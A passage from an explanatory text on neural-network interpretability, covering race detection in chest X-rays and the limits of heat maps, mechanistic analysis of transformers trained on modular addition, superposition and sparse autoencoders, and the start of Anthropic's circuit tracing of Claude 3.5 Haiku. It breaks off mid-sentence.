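All these tests could miss weak cues that a network combines. If each of the nine patches contained a weak version of the same cue, blacking out any one would leave eight, and accuracy would barely change. Similarly, if body shape, bone, disease and camera settings each contributed a little, a network could combine them, and removing any one would make little difference. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of features may be partly responsible, but they could not identify any specific feature that explained the accuracy.

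An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues found lower accuracy, with an AUC of only 0.66 for race on 1,296 chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that the way the earlier team reused networks trained on other data sets hurt performance, but they couldn't check this because they had no access to the images.

### Scanner settings and other hospitals

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether the cue might lie in the shades of grey rather than in any anatomical structure. They counted how many pixels of each shade an X-ray contained and discarded the pixels' positions. From these counts alone, a collection of decision trees predicted race with an AUC of about 0.77. This is well below 0.98, but the counts don't show the shape of a rib or a heart, so at least part of the cue doesn't depend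 on shape.

The shades of grey in an X-ray depend partly on the machine and its settings. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*, found that the way technicians take and process an X-ray affects a network's predictions of race. One factor is the direction of the beam, which usually passes from back to front in patients who can stand, but often from front to back in those too ill to leave their beds. The front-to-back view makes the heart look larger. If patients of different races get these views at different rates, a network can use the view as a clue to race. Correcting for such differences also reduced underdiagnosis and did not require knowing anyone's race.

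This finding can be consistent with the single-machine tests, because a factor can contribute to a prediction without being necessary for it. It also shows that some of the cue comes from how hospitals treat patients and not from patients' bodies, much as the low risk of asthma patients in the pneumonia records came from their care.

Heart ultrasound gave a different result. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos, but they predicted race less accurately and performed poorly across institutions. The researchers thought the networks were inferring race from other known differences between the patient groups. Networks may therefore be able to detect race only in some kinds of scan.

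A network that can detect race might still ignore it when diagnosing disease. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect 14 kinds of finding in chest X-rays, replaced its last layer, and trained only the new layer to predict race. It reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. The other layers therefore contained information about race, though they had not been trained to detect it. But Glocker and colleagues concluded in 2023 that such tests cannot establish whether a network uses this information in its diagnoses. Gichoya and colleagues go too far when they say that networks "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes, because their experiments did not test this.

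In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied networks using six sets of chest X-rays, as well as images of skin and eyes. They measured how well each network's activations predicted race, sex or age, and how much its error rates differed between groups. MIT News (2024) reports that the networks that best predicted these characteristics also had the largest differences in error rates. This is evidence that they were using race and sex as shortcuts, but it doesn't prove it, because something else about a network might increase both.

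Yang and colleagues also retrained networks to reduce the gaps. This worked on patients from the same source as the training data, but often not on patients from other hospitals. There, the fairest networks tended to be those with the least demographic information in their activations. Haoran Zhang, a lead author, therefore advises hospitals with enough data to train models on their own patients, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* (2024). American regulators had approved 671 AI-enabled radiology devices by May 2024, according to the same article. Most hospitals that buy one will not have trained it.

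Researchers were still looking for ways to suppress the cue in 2026, when *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* examined whether preparing chest X-rays differently before training affects how much a network encodes race.

### What a heat map shows

Gichoya and colleagues also tried heat maps for the race networks, but five radiologists who looked at the maps found no anatomical structure that stood out consistently. Heat maps are a poor tool for this job because of how a computer makes them.

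The simplest heat map shows, for each pixel, how much the network's output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The computer calculates this slope, or gradient, as it does in training, but keeps the weights fixed. It then shades each pixel by the size of its gradient.

Suppose a network has two input pixels, a and b, and outputs a × b. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, the slope for a is 0.1 and the slope for b is 0.9. The map shades b nine times as strongly as a, although the network treats the two pixels identically. Or suppose the output is 5a, up to a maximum of 1. When a is 0.6, the output is already at its maximum, so a slight change in a makes no difference. The slope is zero and the map leaves pixel a blank, even though the network uses only that pixel.

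The race study used a method called Grad-CAM, which works from a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. Such a layer contains many coarse grids of activations, and each grid records where in the image one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM first gives each grid a weight, which is the average slope of the output with respect to the activations in that grid. For each cell, it then calculates:

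heat = max(0, w1 × A1 + w2 × A2 + …)

Here A1 is the activation of the first grid in that cell, w1 is the first grid's weight, and so on. Suppose the first grid has an activation of 4 in the top left cell and a weight of 0.5, the second has an activation of 3 in the top right cell and a weight of −1, and all other activations are zero. The top left cell gets a heat of 2. The top right cell would get −3, which the formula replaces with zero. The computer stretches the result over the X-ray, and the doctor sees a glow at the top left.

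The glow means that some pattern there raised the output. Like the saliency maps of skin lesions, it doesn't show whether that pattern was an edge, a texture or general brightness. The map also omits the evidence against the output at the top right. It is coarse, too, because a typical network reduces an X-ray 320 pixels wide to a ten-by-ten grid, so each cell covers a block 32 pixels across.

If the cue for race is present nearly everywhere, a map that highlights one area will be misleading. Gichoya and colleagues covered the highlighted area with a rectangle and tested the network again. The AUC fell but was still at least 0.67.

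Some heat maps depend surprisingly little on the network they are supposed to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network's reasoning should change completely. Maps from a method called guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes at every layer, hardly changed until the randomisation reached the earliest layers. They still showed crisp outlines of the object, much as a simple edge detector would. A viewer who saw the outline of a bird might well conclude that the network had recognised the bird.

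Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Some methods still produced maps that looked much like those for networks trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change when the weights became random, but passing this test is only a minimum standard, since a map can depend on the weights and still leave out what matters about them. In a second study, from 2022, Adebayo and colleagues found that explanation methods may fail to reveal a misleading cue when the user doesn't already suspect it. Even when a map highlights the cue, a slight shift in the shades of grey across an X-ray is harder to recognise than a ruler in a skin photograph.

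### The dispute over post hoc explanations

These findings are part of a wider argument about whether hospitals should rely on post hoc explanations at all. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) sets out the case against them and then replies to it.

Cynthia Rudin, who argued for readable models in place of networks, thinks such explanations have to be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched everything the model computes, people could use it instead of the model. This is a good argument against a simple model meant to stand in for the whole of a complicated one, but it is weaker against explanations of single decisions. In the earlier hospital admission example, the statement that fever and low blood pressure were enough to get one patient admitted was exactly true, but it couldn't replace the model. Rudin also makes a more specific complaint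 about heat maps, that they explain nothing "except where the network is looking".

Marzyeh Ghassemi and Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who both worked on the race study, made a related criticism with Andrew Beam in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). A heat map may highlight part of a lung that contains both signs of pneumonia and irrelevant detail, and a doctor will tend to assume that the network used the signs of pneumonia. The three also argue that even a correct account of how a model reached its answer doesn't show that the answer is right. They would prefer hospitals to test models thoroughly on different groups of patients, which is close to London's view that networks should go through trials, as drugs do.

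Boris Babic and colleagues, also in 2021, called post hoc explanations "fool's gold". They argued that such an explanation is only a second model's rationalisation of what the first model did, and that it leaves doctors thinking they understand the first model when they don't.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations do not reproduce a network's reasoning, but argue that they can still be useful. Scientists learn from idealised models they know to be false, and doctors rely on each other's explanations even though these often don't match how the judgement was reached. Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. Being able to predict this is a kind of understanding, and the kind an auditor needs, even if the explanation leaves out how the model works inside.

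They also argue that an explanation can help a doctor justify a decision when combined with other information, such as the model's record and the data used to train it. One of their own footnotes illustrates a problem with this. In it, a manager turns down a proposal, citing a lack of money, but the real reason is that the proposal threatens the manager's job. The lack of money may be a good reason to turn it down, but the manager would still say no if money became available. Similarly, a heat map over a suspicious shadow may give a doctor a good reason to order another scan without helping the doctor predict what the network will do with the next patient.

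To keep doctors from trusting explanations too much, Hatherley and colleagues suggest making them record their own judgement first, or wait thirty seconds before seeing the model's answer. They see post hoc explanations as one tool among several and do not claim that these explanations solve the problem.

### Did heat maps make radiologists more accurate?

The defence's main evidence that explanations help doctors is *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which found that heat maps made radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate. In the study, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lesion. Every radiologist saw a network's score for each image, and about half, chosen at random, also saw a heat map.

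Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of X-rays with lesions that a radiologist flags and the share of clear X-rays that the radiologist does not flag. The third row of the table follows from the first two.

| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| X-rays with lesions flagged | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Clear X-rays passed | 67.8% | 77.2% |
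| Correct network predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong network predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The gain is real, but it could be quite small, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 8.3 points. The radiologists with heat maps found no more lesions, but they raised fewer false alarms, about 10 instead of 14 among the 43 clear X-rays. The reduction is useful because each false alarm can mean an unnecessary CT scan.

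The last row counts against the defence, because radiologists with heat maps overruled fewer of the network's wrong predictions than those without. Hatherley and colleagues quote the study's statement that experts with heat maps were more likely to follow the network when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. This was true of factory workers in the study's other experiment, who checked circuit boards for defects and overruled 96.9% of wrong predictions with heat maps, compared with 86.4% without. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for the difference among radiologists, and it rests on very few images. On its own, the network was wrong about only five X-rays, missing two of the seven with lesions and flagging three of the 43 clear ones.

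A simpler explanation fits all the radiologists' figures. The heat maps made them agree with the network more often, on about 79% of the images instead of 69%. Because the network classified 45 of the 50 images correctly, agreeing with it more often improved their accuracy, whether or not the maps helped them judge any particular image. Senoner and colleagues could have tested this by showing a third group heat maps from a network with random weights. If that group had improved as much, the real maps would have worked by making the network's score more persuasive.

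Agreeing more with a network is harmful when the network is biased. In a 2023 experiment, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians descriptions of hospital patients, with chest X-rays and a model's predictions. When the model was a standard one, adding heat maps improved the clinicians' accuracy by a further 1.5 percentage points. Models that were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients, reduced accuracy by 11.3 points. Heat maps did not significantly reduce this loss, even though some of them highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

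A racial bias would probably be harder to notice, because radiologists can't see race in the X-ray and a heat map highlighting the lungs would look normal. Gichoya and colleagues recommend comparing a network's error rates between racial groups, which requires hospitals to record patients' race. Unlike the bank in the mortgage example, a hospital can sometimes find out that it wrongly turned someone away, when a patient whose X-ray the network passed as clear comes back ill.

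## A small network trained on modular addition

Researchers could not say what the X-ray networks were detecting, partly because nobody knows what race looks like on an X-ray. A network is easier to analyze when people already understand the mathematics of its task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a network that adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 = 120, which leaves a remainder of 7. This is called addition modulo 113, and it works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours.

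The network is a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Its input is two numbers, a and b, each from 0 to 112, followed by an equals sign. It first looks up a list of 128 values for each number, called the number's embedding. An attention layer with four parts, or heads, then combines information from a and b. The result goes through a layer of 512 units like those in the toy network at the start, and then an output layer gives each of the 113 possible answers a score. The network's answer is the one with the highest score. The network has about 227,000 weights. Before training, it has no information about the order of the numbers, so 7 and 8 are just two different symbols.

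Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, about 3,830 pairs, and tested it on the rest. After about 1,400 passes through the training pairs, the network had memorised them but still did badly on the test pairs. Its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100% at around the 10,000th pass. Power and colleagues, who first reported such delays in 2022, called them grokking.

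The delay depends on the amount of data and on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. With 60% or more of the pairs, the network generalised without a delay, and with 20% or less it had not generalised after 40,000 passes. It never generalised without weight decay or something similar. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorising more examples requires larger weights, whereas a general method of adding needs weights of the same size for any number of examples. With enough examples, the general method needs smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay slowly pushes the network towards it.

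### Adding by rotation

The general method treats numbers as angles. On a clock face with 113 hours, each hour takes up about 3.19°, so 100 is at 318.6° and 20 is at 63.7°. These angles add up to 382.3°, which is a full turn plus 22.3°, the angle of 7. Going past a full turn has the same effect as taking the remainder after dividing by 113.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. It can get the coordinates of the sum of two angles by multiplying the coordinates it has:

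cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The attention layer and the 512 units compute these approximately. The output layer then rotates the result back by the angle of each possible answer c. If c is correct, the remaining angle is zero and its cosine is 1, the maximum.

The network does this on several circles at once. On a circle with frequency k, neighbouring numbers are k steps apart instead of one. The score for an answer c adds up the results from all the circles:

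score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The table gives some scores for 100 + 20 with only two frequencies, 1 and 50.

| Answer | k = 1 | k = 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.935 | 0.063 |
| 59 | −0.969 | 0.998 | 0.030 |
| 16 | 0.877 | 0.994 | 1.871 |

With k = 1 alone, 7 scores less than 0.002 higher than 8. The network's arithmetic is approximate, so a small error could reverse their order. At k = 50, 7 and 8 are almost on opposite sides of the circle, but 59 is right next to 7. Using both frequencies rules out 8 and 59, but 16 still scores almost as high as 7. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all count equally, 7 scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

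### How the researchers checked the explanation

Nanda and colleagues' first clue was a wave pattern in the weights. As the input number increases from 0 to 112, each of the 128 embedding values rises and falls. They separated these waves into frequencies with a Fourier transform, which the X-ray researchers had used on images. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were substantially present, and the later layers used five of those. The activations of individual units also repeated regularly, with the first unit, for example, having a frequency of 42.

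Nanda and colleagues then compared the network's numbers with the formulas. The weights from the 512 units to the 113 answers form a table of 57,856 numbers. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce this table with a remainder less than 0.55% of its size. If the explanation is right, the signals these waves receive from the units should be the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. That cosine and sine explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the signals. A formula with just five adjustable numbers, one for each frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the about 1.4 million scores the network produces across all the pairs.

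A good fit doesn't prove that the network relies on the pattern, so Nanda and colleagues also used ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while removing everything except the five cut its loss by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 units with simple formulas, each using a single frequency, raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. When they removed the ten signals that the output waves pick up, the loss was 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving every answer an equal chance.

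This is far better evidence than a heat map, because the explanation predicted which changes would ruin the network and which would not. Nanda and colleagues concluded that it is possible to "fully reverse engineer trained networks", which is a little too strong even for this one. The other 79 units had no good formula, and 5% of the variance in the scores was unexplained. The unexplained parts seem to be mostly noise, since the network did better without them, but the explanation still describes a tidier network than the real one. It also has a gap, because the 512 units can't multiply directly, and Nanda and colleagues showed that they produce the right products but not how they do it.

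### During the delay

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues checked when the network had started using them. At each stage of training, they removed these frequencies from the scores and measured how much worse the network did on its training pairs. In the first 1,400 passes, the frequencies hardly mattered. From then until about pass 9,400, the network depended on them more and more, although its test results barely changed. Then weight decay removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the general method, and test accuracy jumped.

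Someone who looked only at test results would have seen almost no progress for 8,000 passes. But the researchers could make these measurements only because they already knew which frequencies the finished network used, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

The method may be present even in networks that never generalise. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks without attention, trained with so many wrong labels that they got only 0.40% of answers right. The researchers measured where on the circle each unit's wave began. The idealised networks they built from these measurements got 95.8% right. They infer that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there.

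None of this explains why training produced these five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues trained the same network from four other random starts, each run produced a different set of three or four frequencies, such as 40, 44 and 53. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of frequencies to the random starting weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) argues that earlier work had not fully explained why training produces waves at all, since the fact that waves can do modular addition doesn't mean that training has to produce them. So the network has much less inference opacity than it once did, but some of its training opacity remains.

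### The clock and the pizza

Other networks learn modular addition differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some used the method Nanda and colleagues found, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. Others used a different method, called the pizza.

A clock face can illustrate the pizza algorithm. The midpoint of a straight line between 1 and 2 lies in the direction of 1.5 from the centre. The midpoint between 12 and 3 lies in the same direction, and the midpoint between 7 and 8 lies in the opposite direction, towards 7.5. All three pairs add up to 3 on the clock. In general, pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so a network can find the answer by averaging the two points and working out which line the average is on. The areas around the lines look like slices of pizza.

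The method has a weakness when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some come close, and the scores for those pairs are weak:

score(c) = sum over k of |cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

The second factor is the clock's score, and the first factor shrinks this score when a and b are nearly opposite on that circle. Using several circles helps because a pair that is nearly opposite on one is usually not on another.

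To test this, Zhong and colleagues cut a pizza network's embeddings down to a single circle. The network then got only 32.8% of sums right and failed at particular differences between a and b, as the formula predicts. With three circles it got 91.4% right. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

A network's design partly determines which method it learns. The clock method uses multiplication, which attention can perform. The pizza method needs only absolute values, which two ordinary units can compute, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it could not respond to the input, the networks learned the pizza method. As they gradually let attention vary, the networks switched to the clock method, and wider networks switched later.

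A network that uses the clock algorithm and one that uses the pizza algorithm both get all 3,481 possible sums right, so nobody could tell them apart by checking their answers. The counting and comparing toy networks, by contrast, give different answers on some inputs.

Some networks used other methods. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy had circular embeddings, and the share was 6% to 12% among networks with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these for later study. Their test for a circle was strict, so some of the networks it excluded may have used something close to a clock or a pizza.

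### Is there one method behind them all?

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) repeated the result for 113 numbers as part of an attempt to find a general method for a family of tasks. One of these tasks is combining permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. Stander and colleagues later analyzed networks trained on that task and found a different method, based on sorting the permutations into groups.

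Groupings of numbers may be the common element. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) start from the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 has remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second narrows it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is in both groups.

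This doesn't work directly for 113, which is prime and so can't be split into smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks use an approximate version, in which a group consists of numbers close together on one of the circles. In the earlier example, the circle for k = 1 puts 7 and 8 in the same group, and the circle for k = 50 separates them. The right answer is the number in the right group on every circle.

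They also prove that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, the right answer will lead by a tenth of the top score with 90% probability if the network uses six random frequencies for a modulus of 113, or 13 for a modulus of a million. They found this slow growth in clocks, pizzas and networks without attention. When they replaced the units in networks of one to four layers with simple waves or sums of waves, accuracy generally held up.

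This description fits both clock and pizza networks because it leaves out how the units do the calculation. The two networks follow the same high-level rule but carry it out differently, so a person could have what Creel calls functional transparency without structural transparency. The level that matters depends on the question. The shared description explains why a few frequencies are enough, but only the pizza formula explains why some pairs get weaker scores.

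A network with one middle layer and no embeddings learns every available frequency, but adding embeddings or another layer reduces the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues don't know why, and they admit that this is a large gap in their own account.

Sometimes a network looks complicated only because people describe it in the wrong terms. Networks trained to multiply modulo 113 seemed to use all the frequencies at once, and researchers thought their method was less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that these networks multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 113, every number except zero is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵. When the numbers are relabelled by exponent, the same weights turn out to use only a few clean frequencies. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization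 in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar waves in an image-generating network that learned to add from pictures of numbers.

### From explanations to proofs

A plausible explanation can still be wrong or incomplete, so some researchers have tried to turn explanations into mathematical guarantees. The simplest way to prove how accurate a network is is to run it on every possible input. That works for 12,769 pairs of numbers, but there are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers. Researchers who understand how a network works may be able to prove, with far less computation, that it is right at least, say, 90% of the time. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a way of grading explanations, where a better one should give a higher guaranteed accuracy, a shorter proof, or both.

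*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried this on small transformers that pick the largest number from a list. More understanding led to shorter proofs. The main obstacle was small errors that follow no pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all these errors add up, so the guarantee quickly weakens.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to pizza networks and also explained the missing middle step, at least for these networks. They found that the units for each frequency together estimate the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each unit contributes one rectangle, and its weights determine the rectangle's position, width and height. The exact area under the curve is proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59), the score the network needs.

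In the main example, the rectangles differed from the exact result by 3% to 5%. Without running every input, Yip and colleagues could prove only that the error was at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. This shows that the explanation captures something real, because without it they could not have proved any useful limit. But the limit is more than ten times the actual error, and it applies to one layer rather than to the accuracy of the whole network. They say they don't know an efficient way to calculate how much the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel out.

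The explanation also fits some networks better than others. Of the 151 networks trained, 100 had units whose input and output frequencies all matched, and 54 of those 100 had fairly evenly spread rectangles.

The clock formula fitted the main network's scores better than the pizza formula did, explaining 98% of the variance compared with 86%, even though the network mainly used the pizza method. This happened because most units also had a weaker second wave, at twice the main frequency, which strengthened the scores for nearly opposite pairs and made the output look like that of the clock method. A researcher who had compared only the final scores with the two formulas would have identified the wrong method.

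### What this means for larger networks

The modular addition network shows that a network can start with random weights, learn only from examples, and still end up with a method that people can write down in a few lines and check. Training is hard to predict, as Stein and Raidl described, but researchers still understood most of the trained network.

However, this network was easy to study because it does one task and the researchers could run it on every possible input. It also uses familiar mathematics, sines and cosines, so researchers who saw waves in the weights knew what to try next. By contrast, nobody has an exact formula for predicting who will repay a mortgage, and a network that predicts this well may use many weak cues that have no shorter description.

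Even with these advantages, the work was also slow. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that larger models would need automated methods. They were unsure whether all of a large model's sophisticated behaviour has an explanation that people could understand. Yip and colleagues explained the middle layer of a related network nearly two years later, and researchers were still publishing on the task in October 2026. A language model such as Claude 3.5 Haiku also adds numbers, but it does thousands of other tasks too.

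A network can learn either the clock or the pizza algorithm, which causes a further problem because companies retrain and modify their models all the time. Suppose engineers spent a year working out how one version of a network makes its decisions, then changed its attention layer slightly and trained it again. The new version might pass all the same tests but work in a different way, and the engineers would have to examine it again to find out.

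## Claude 3.5 Haiku and neurons with many meanings

The networks that learned modular addition had only one task. A language model predicts the next word or piece of a word in a text, so training rewards it for representing almost anything people write about. The obvious way to study such a model is to collect the texts that activate each of its units, which researchers often call neurons.

With image networks this sometimes works well. In Inception v1, a forerunner of the skin-cancer network, many units in the early layers each respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve. But in 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described a unit deeper in the same network that responded to cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found a unit in a small language model that was active for academic citations,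 English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so a person who saw it switch on would not know which of these the model was processing.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues write in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that units with one clear meaning seem rare in large language models. They attribute this to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units, so features have to share units.

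### Five features in two units

Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to show superposition directly. They gave it five made-up features, each of which was zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to pack all five values into two units and then recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of five values, h is the pair of activations, and x′ is the list of recovered values. W contains two weights for each feature. These are the coordinates of an arrow on a plane whose axes are the activations of the two units, and this arrow is the feature's direction. To recover a feature, the network measures how far h reaches along that feature's arrow, adds a constant from b, and replaces a negative result with zero. The loss was the squared error, with errors on some features counting more than errors on others.

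When all five features were always on, the network stored only the two most important, as arrows at right angles. When each feature was off 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon, 72° apart.

The table gives the directions for a pentagon whose arrows have length 1. The last two columns show how far h reaches along each arrow, before the network adds the constant.

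| Feature | Angle | First unit | Second unit | Only feature 1 on | Features 1 and 3 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

If only feature 1 is on, its two neighbours still have readings of cos 72° = 0.31, although they are off. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. Adding a constant of −0.31 to every reading removes it, because the neighbours drop to zero and negative readings become zero anyway. Only feature 1 is left, with a reading of 0.69 instead of 1. Making the arrows about 1.2 times as long, with a more negative constant to match, would bring it back to 1.

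The scheme can fail badly when two features are on together. With features 1 and 3 on, the same constant leaves only feature 2 in the output, at 0.31, even though feature 2 is off.

So superposition is worthwhile only if such collisions are rare. If each of the five features is on 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are on at once in about 8% of cases. If each is on 1% of the time, this drops to about 0.1%. Many features of real text are rarer still, since most words don't refer to any particular person or town.

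The trade-off is easy to calculate for two equally important features and a single unit. The network can store the first feature and always guess the average for the second. Or it can store both, the first as a positive activation and the second as a negative one, which causes errors only when both are on and partly cancel out. If each feature is on for a share p of the time, the average squared errors are:

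ignoring one feature: p/3 − p²/4

sharing the unit: p²/3

When both features are always on, the error is 0.333 with sharing, four times the 0.083 without it. When each is on 10% of the time, the error is about 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 without it. Elhage and colleagues found in their experiments that the best arrangement changes abruptly as features become rarer. They also found that a network never shares in this way if it lacks the step that replaces negative values with zero.

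In the pentagon, the activation of one unit isn't enough to identify the active feature. An activation of 0.31 in the first unit could mean that feature 2 is fully on, that feature 5 is fully on, or that feature 1 is on at about a third of its strength. The second unit distinguishes these cases, because it would be 0.95, −0.95 or 0 respectively. Each feature is represented by a direction, which involves both units. Ablating the first unit wouldn't show what it represents either, because it would disturb all five features.

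A layer with n units has at most n directions that are all at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A layer with thousands of units could therefore store many more features than it has units, with only a little interference between any two.

It is less certain how much of this applies to real models. Elhage and colleagues thought the neat shapes in their toy networks seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be partly peculiar to those networks. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) offers a theory of why the shapes form, assuming the network uses nearly all its capacity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the shapes change with the training objective, and that features that tend to occur together can form clusters or rings. It also cites evidence that language models store some quantities along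 curves and some concepts in several dimensions, so the idea of one arrow per feature is also a simplification.

### Splitting activations into features

In the toy network, the researchers knew the features because they had made them up. With a real model they have only the activations, and must work out both the features and their directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do this. It turns a layer's activations h into a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

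f = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ × (f1 + f2 + …)

The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second part, called an L1 penalty, penalises every active feature in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

The pentagon shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose the activations are (1, 0). Feature 1 at a strength of 1 rebuilds them perfectly, but so do features 2 and 5 together at a strength of 1.62 each, because their vertical parts cancel. The penalty is λ for the first solution and 3.24λ for the second, so training favours the first. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that make it most active. The method's main attraction is that they don't have to decide beforehand what features to look for.

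The penalty also makes feature values too low. With λ = 0.2, the loss in this example is lowest when feature 1 is 0.9 instead of 1, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reduced this problem by calculating which features are on separately from how strong they are, and applying the penalty only to the first calculation.

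Other faults are harder to fix. The reconstruction is never perfect, and nobody knows what the missing part contains. When researchers allow more features, a broad feature often splits into several narrow ones, and there is no obvious point at which to stop adding more.

Features can also absorb one another. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Training favours switching on fewer features, so the autoencoder may switch on only the second and let its direction include the information about the letter. The first feature then stays off for "short", and anyone who relies on its label will miss that word. Such gaps would be a serious problem for an auditor monitoring a feature labelled "race" or "address".

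Results also vary between training runs. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that, in one large example, autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts shared only about 30% of their features. This makes it hard to regard the features as the model's own parts. In a more direct test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data whose true features were known, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Real activations may be easier or harder, but no one can test them this way because their true features are unknown.

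### A replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025 Anthropic published two studies that used a related method on its own models. In its summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the company admits that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

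Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, like the modular addition network, with attention layers that move information between words and layers of ordinary units. The team trained a substitute for the ordinary units, called a cross-layer transcoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder takes a layer's input and predicts its output, so its features can stand in for the units. "Cross-layer" means that a feature takes its input from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The loss again has two parts:

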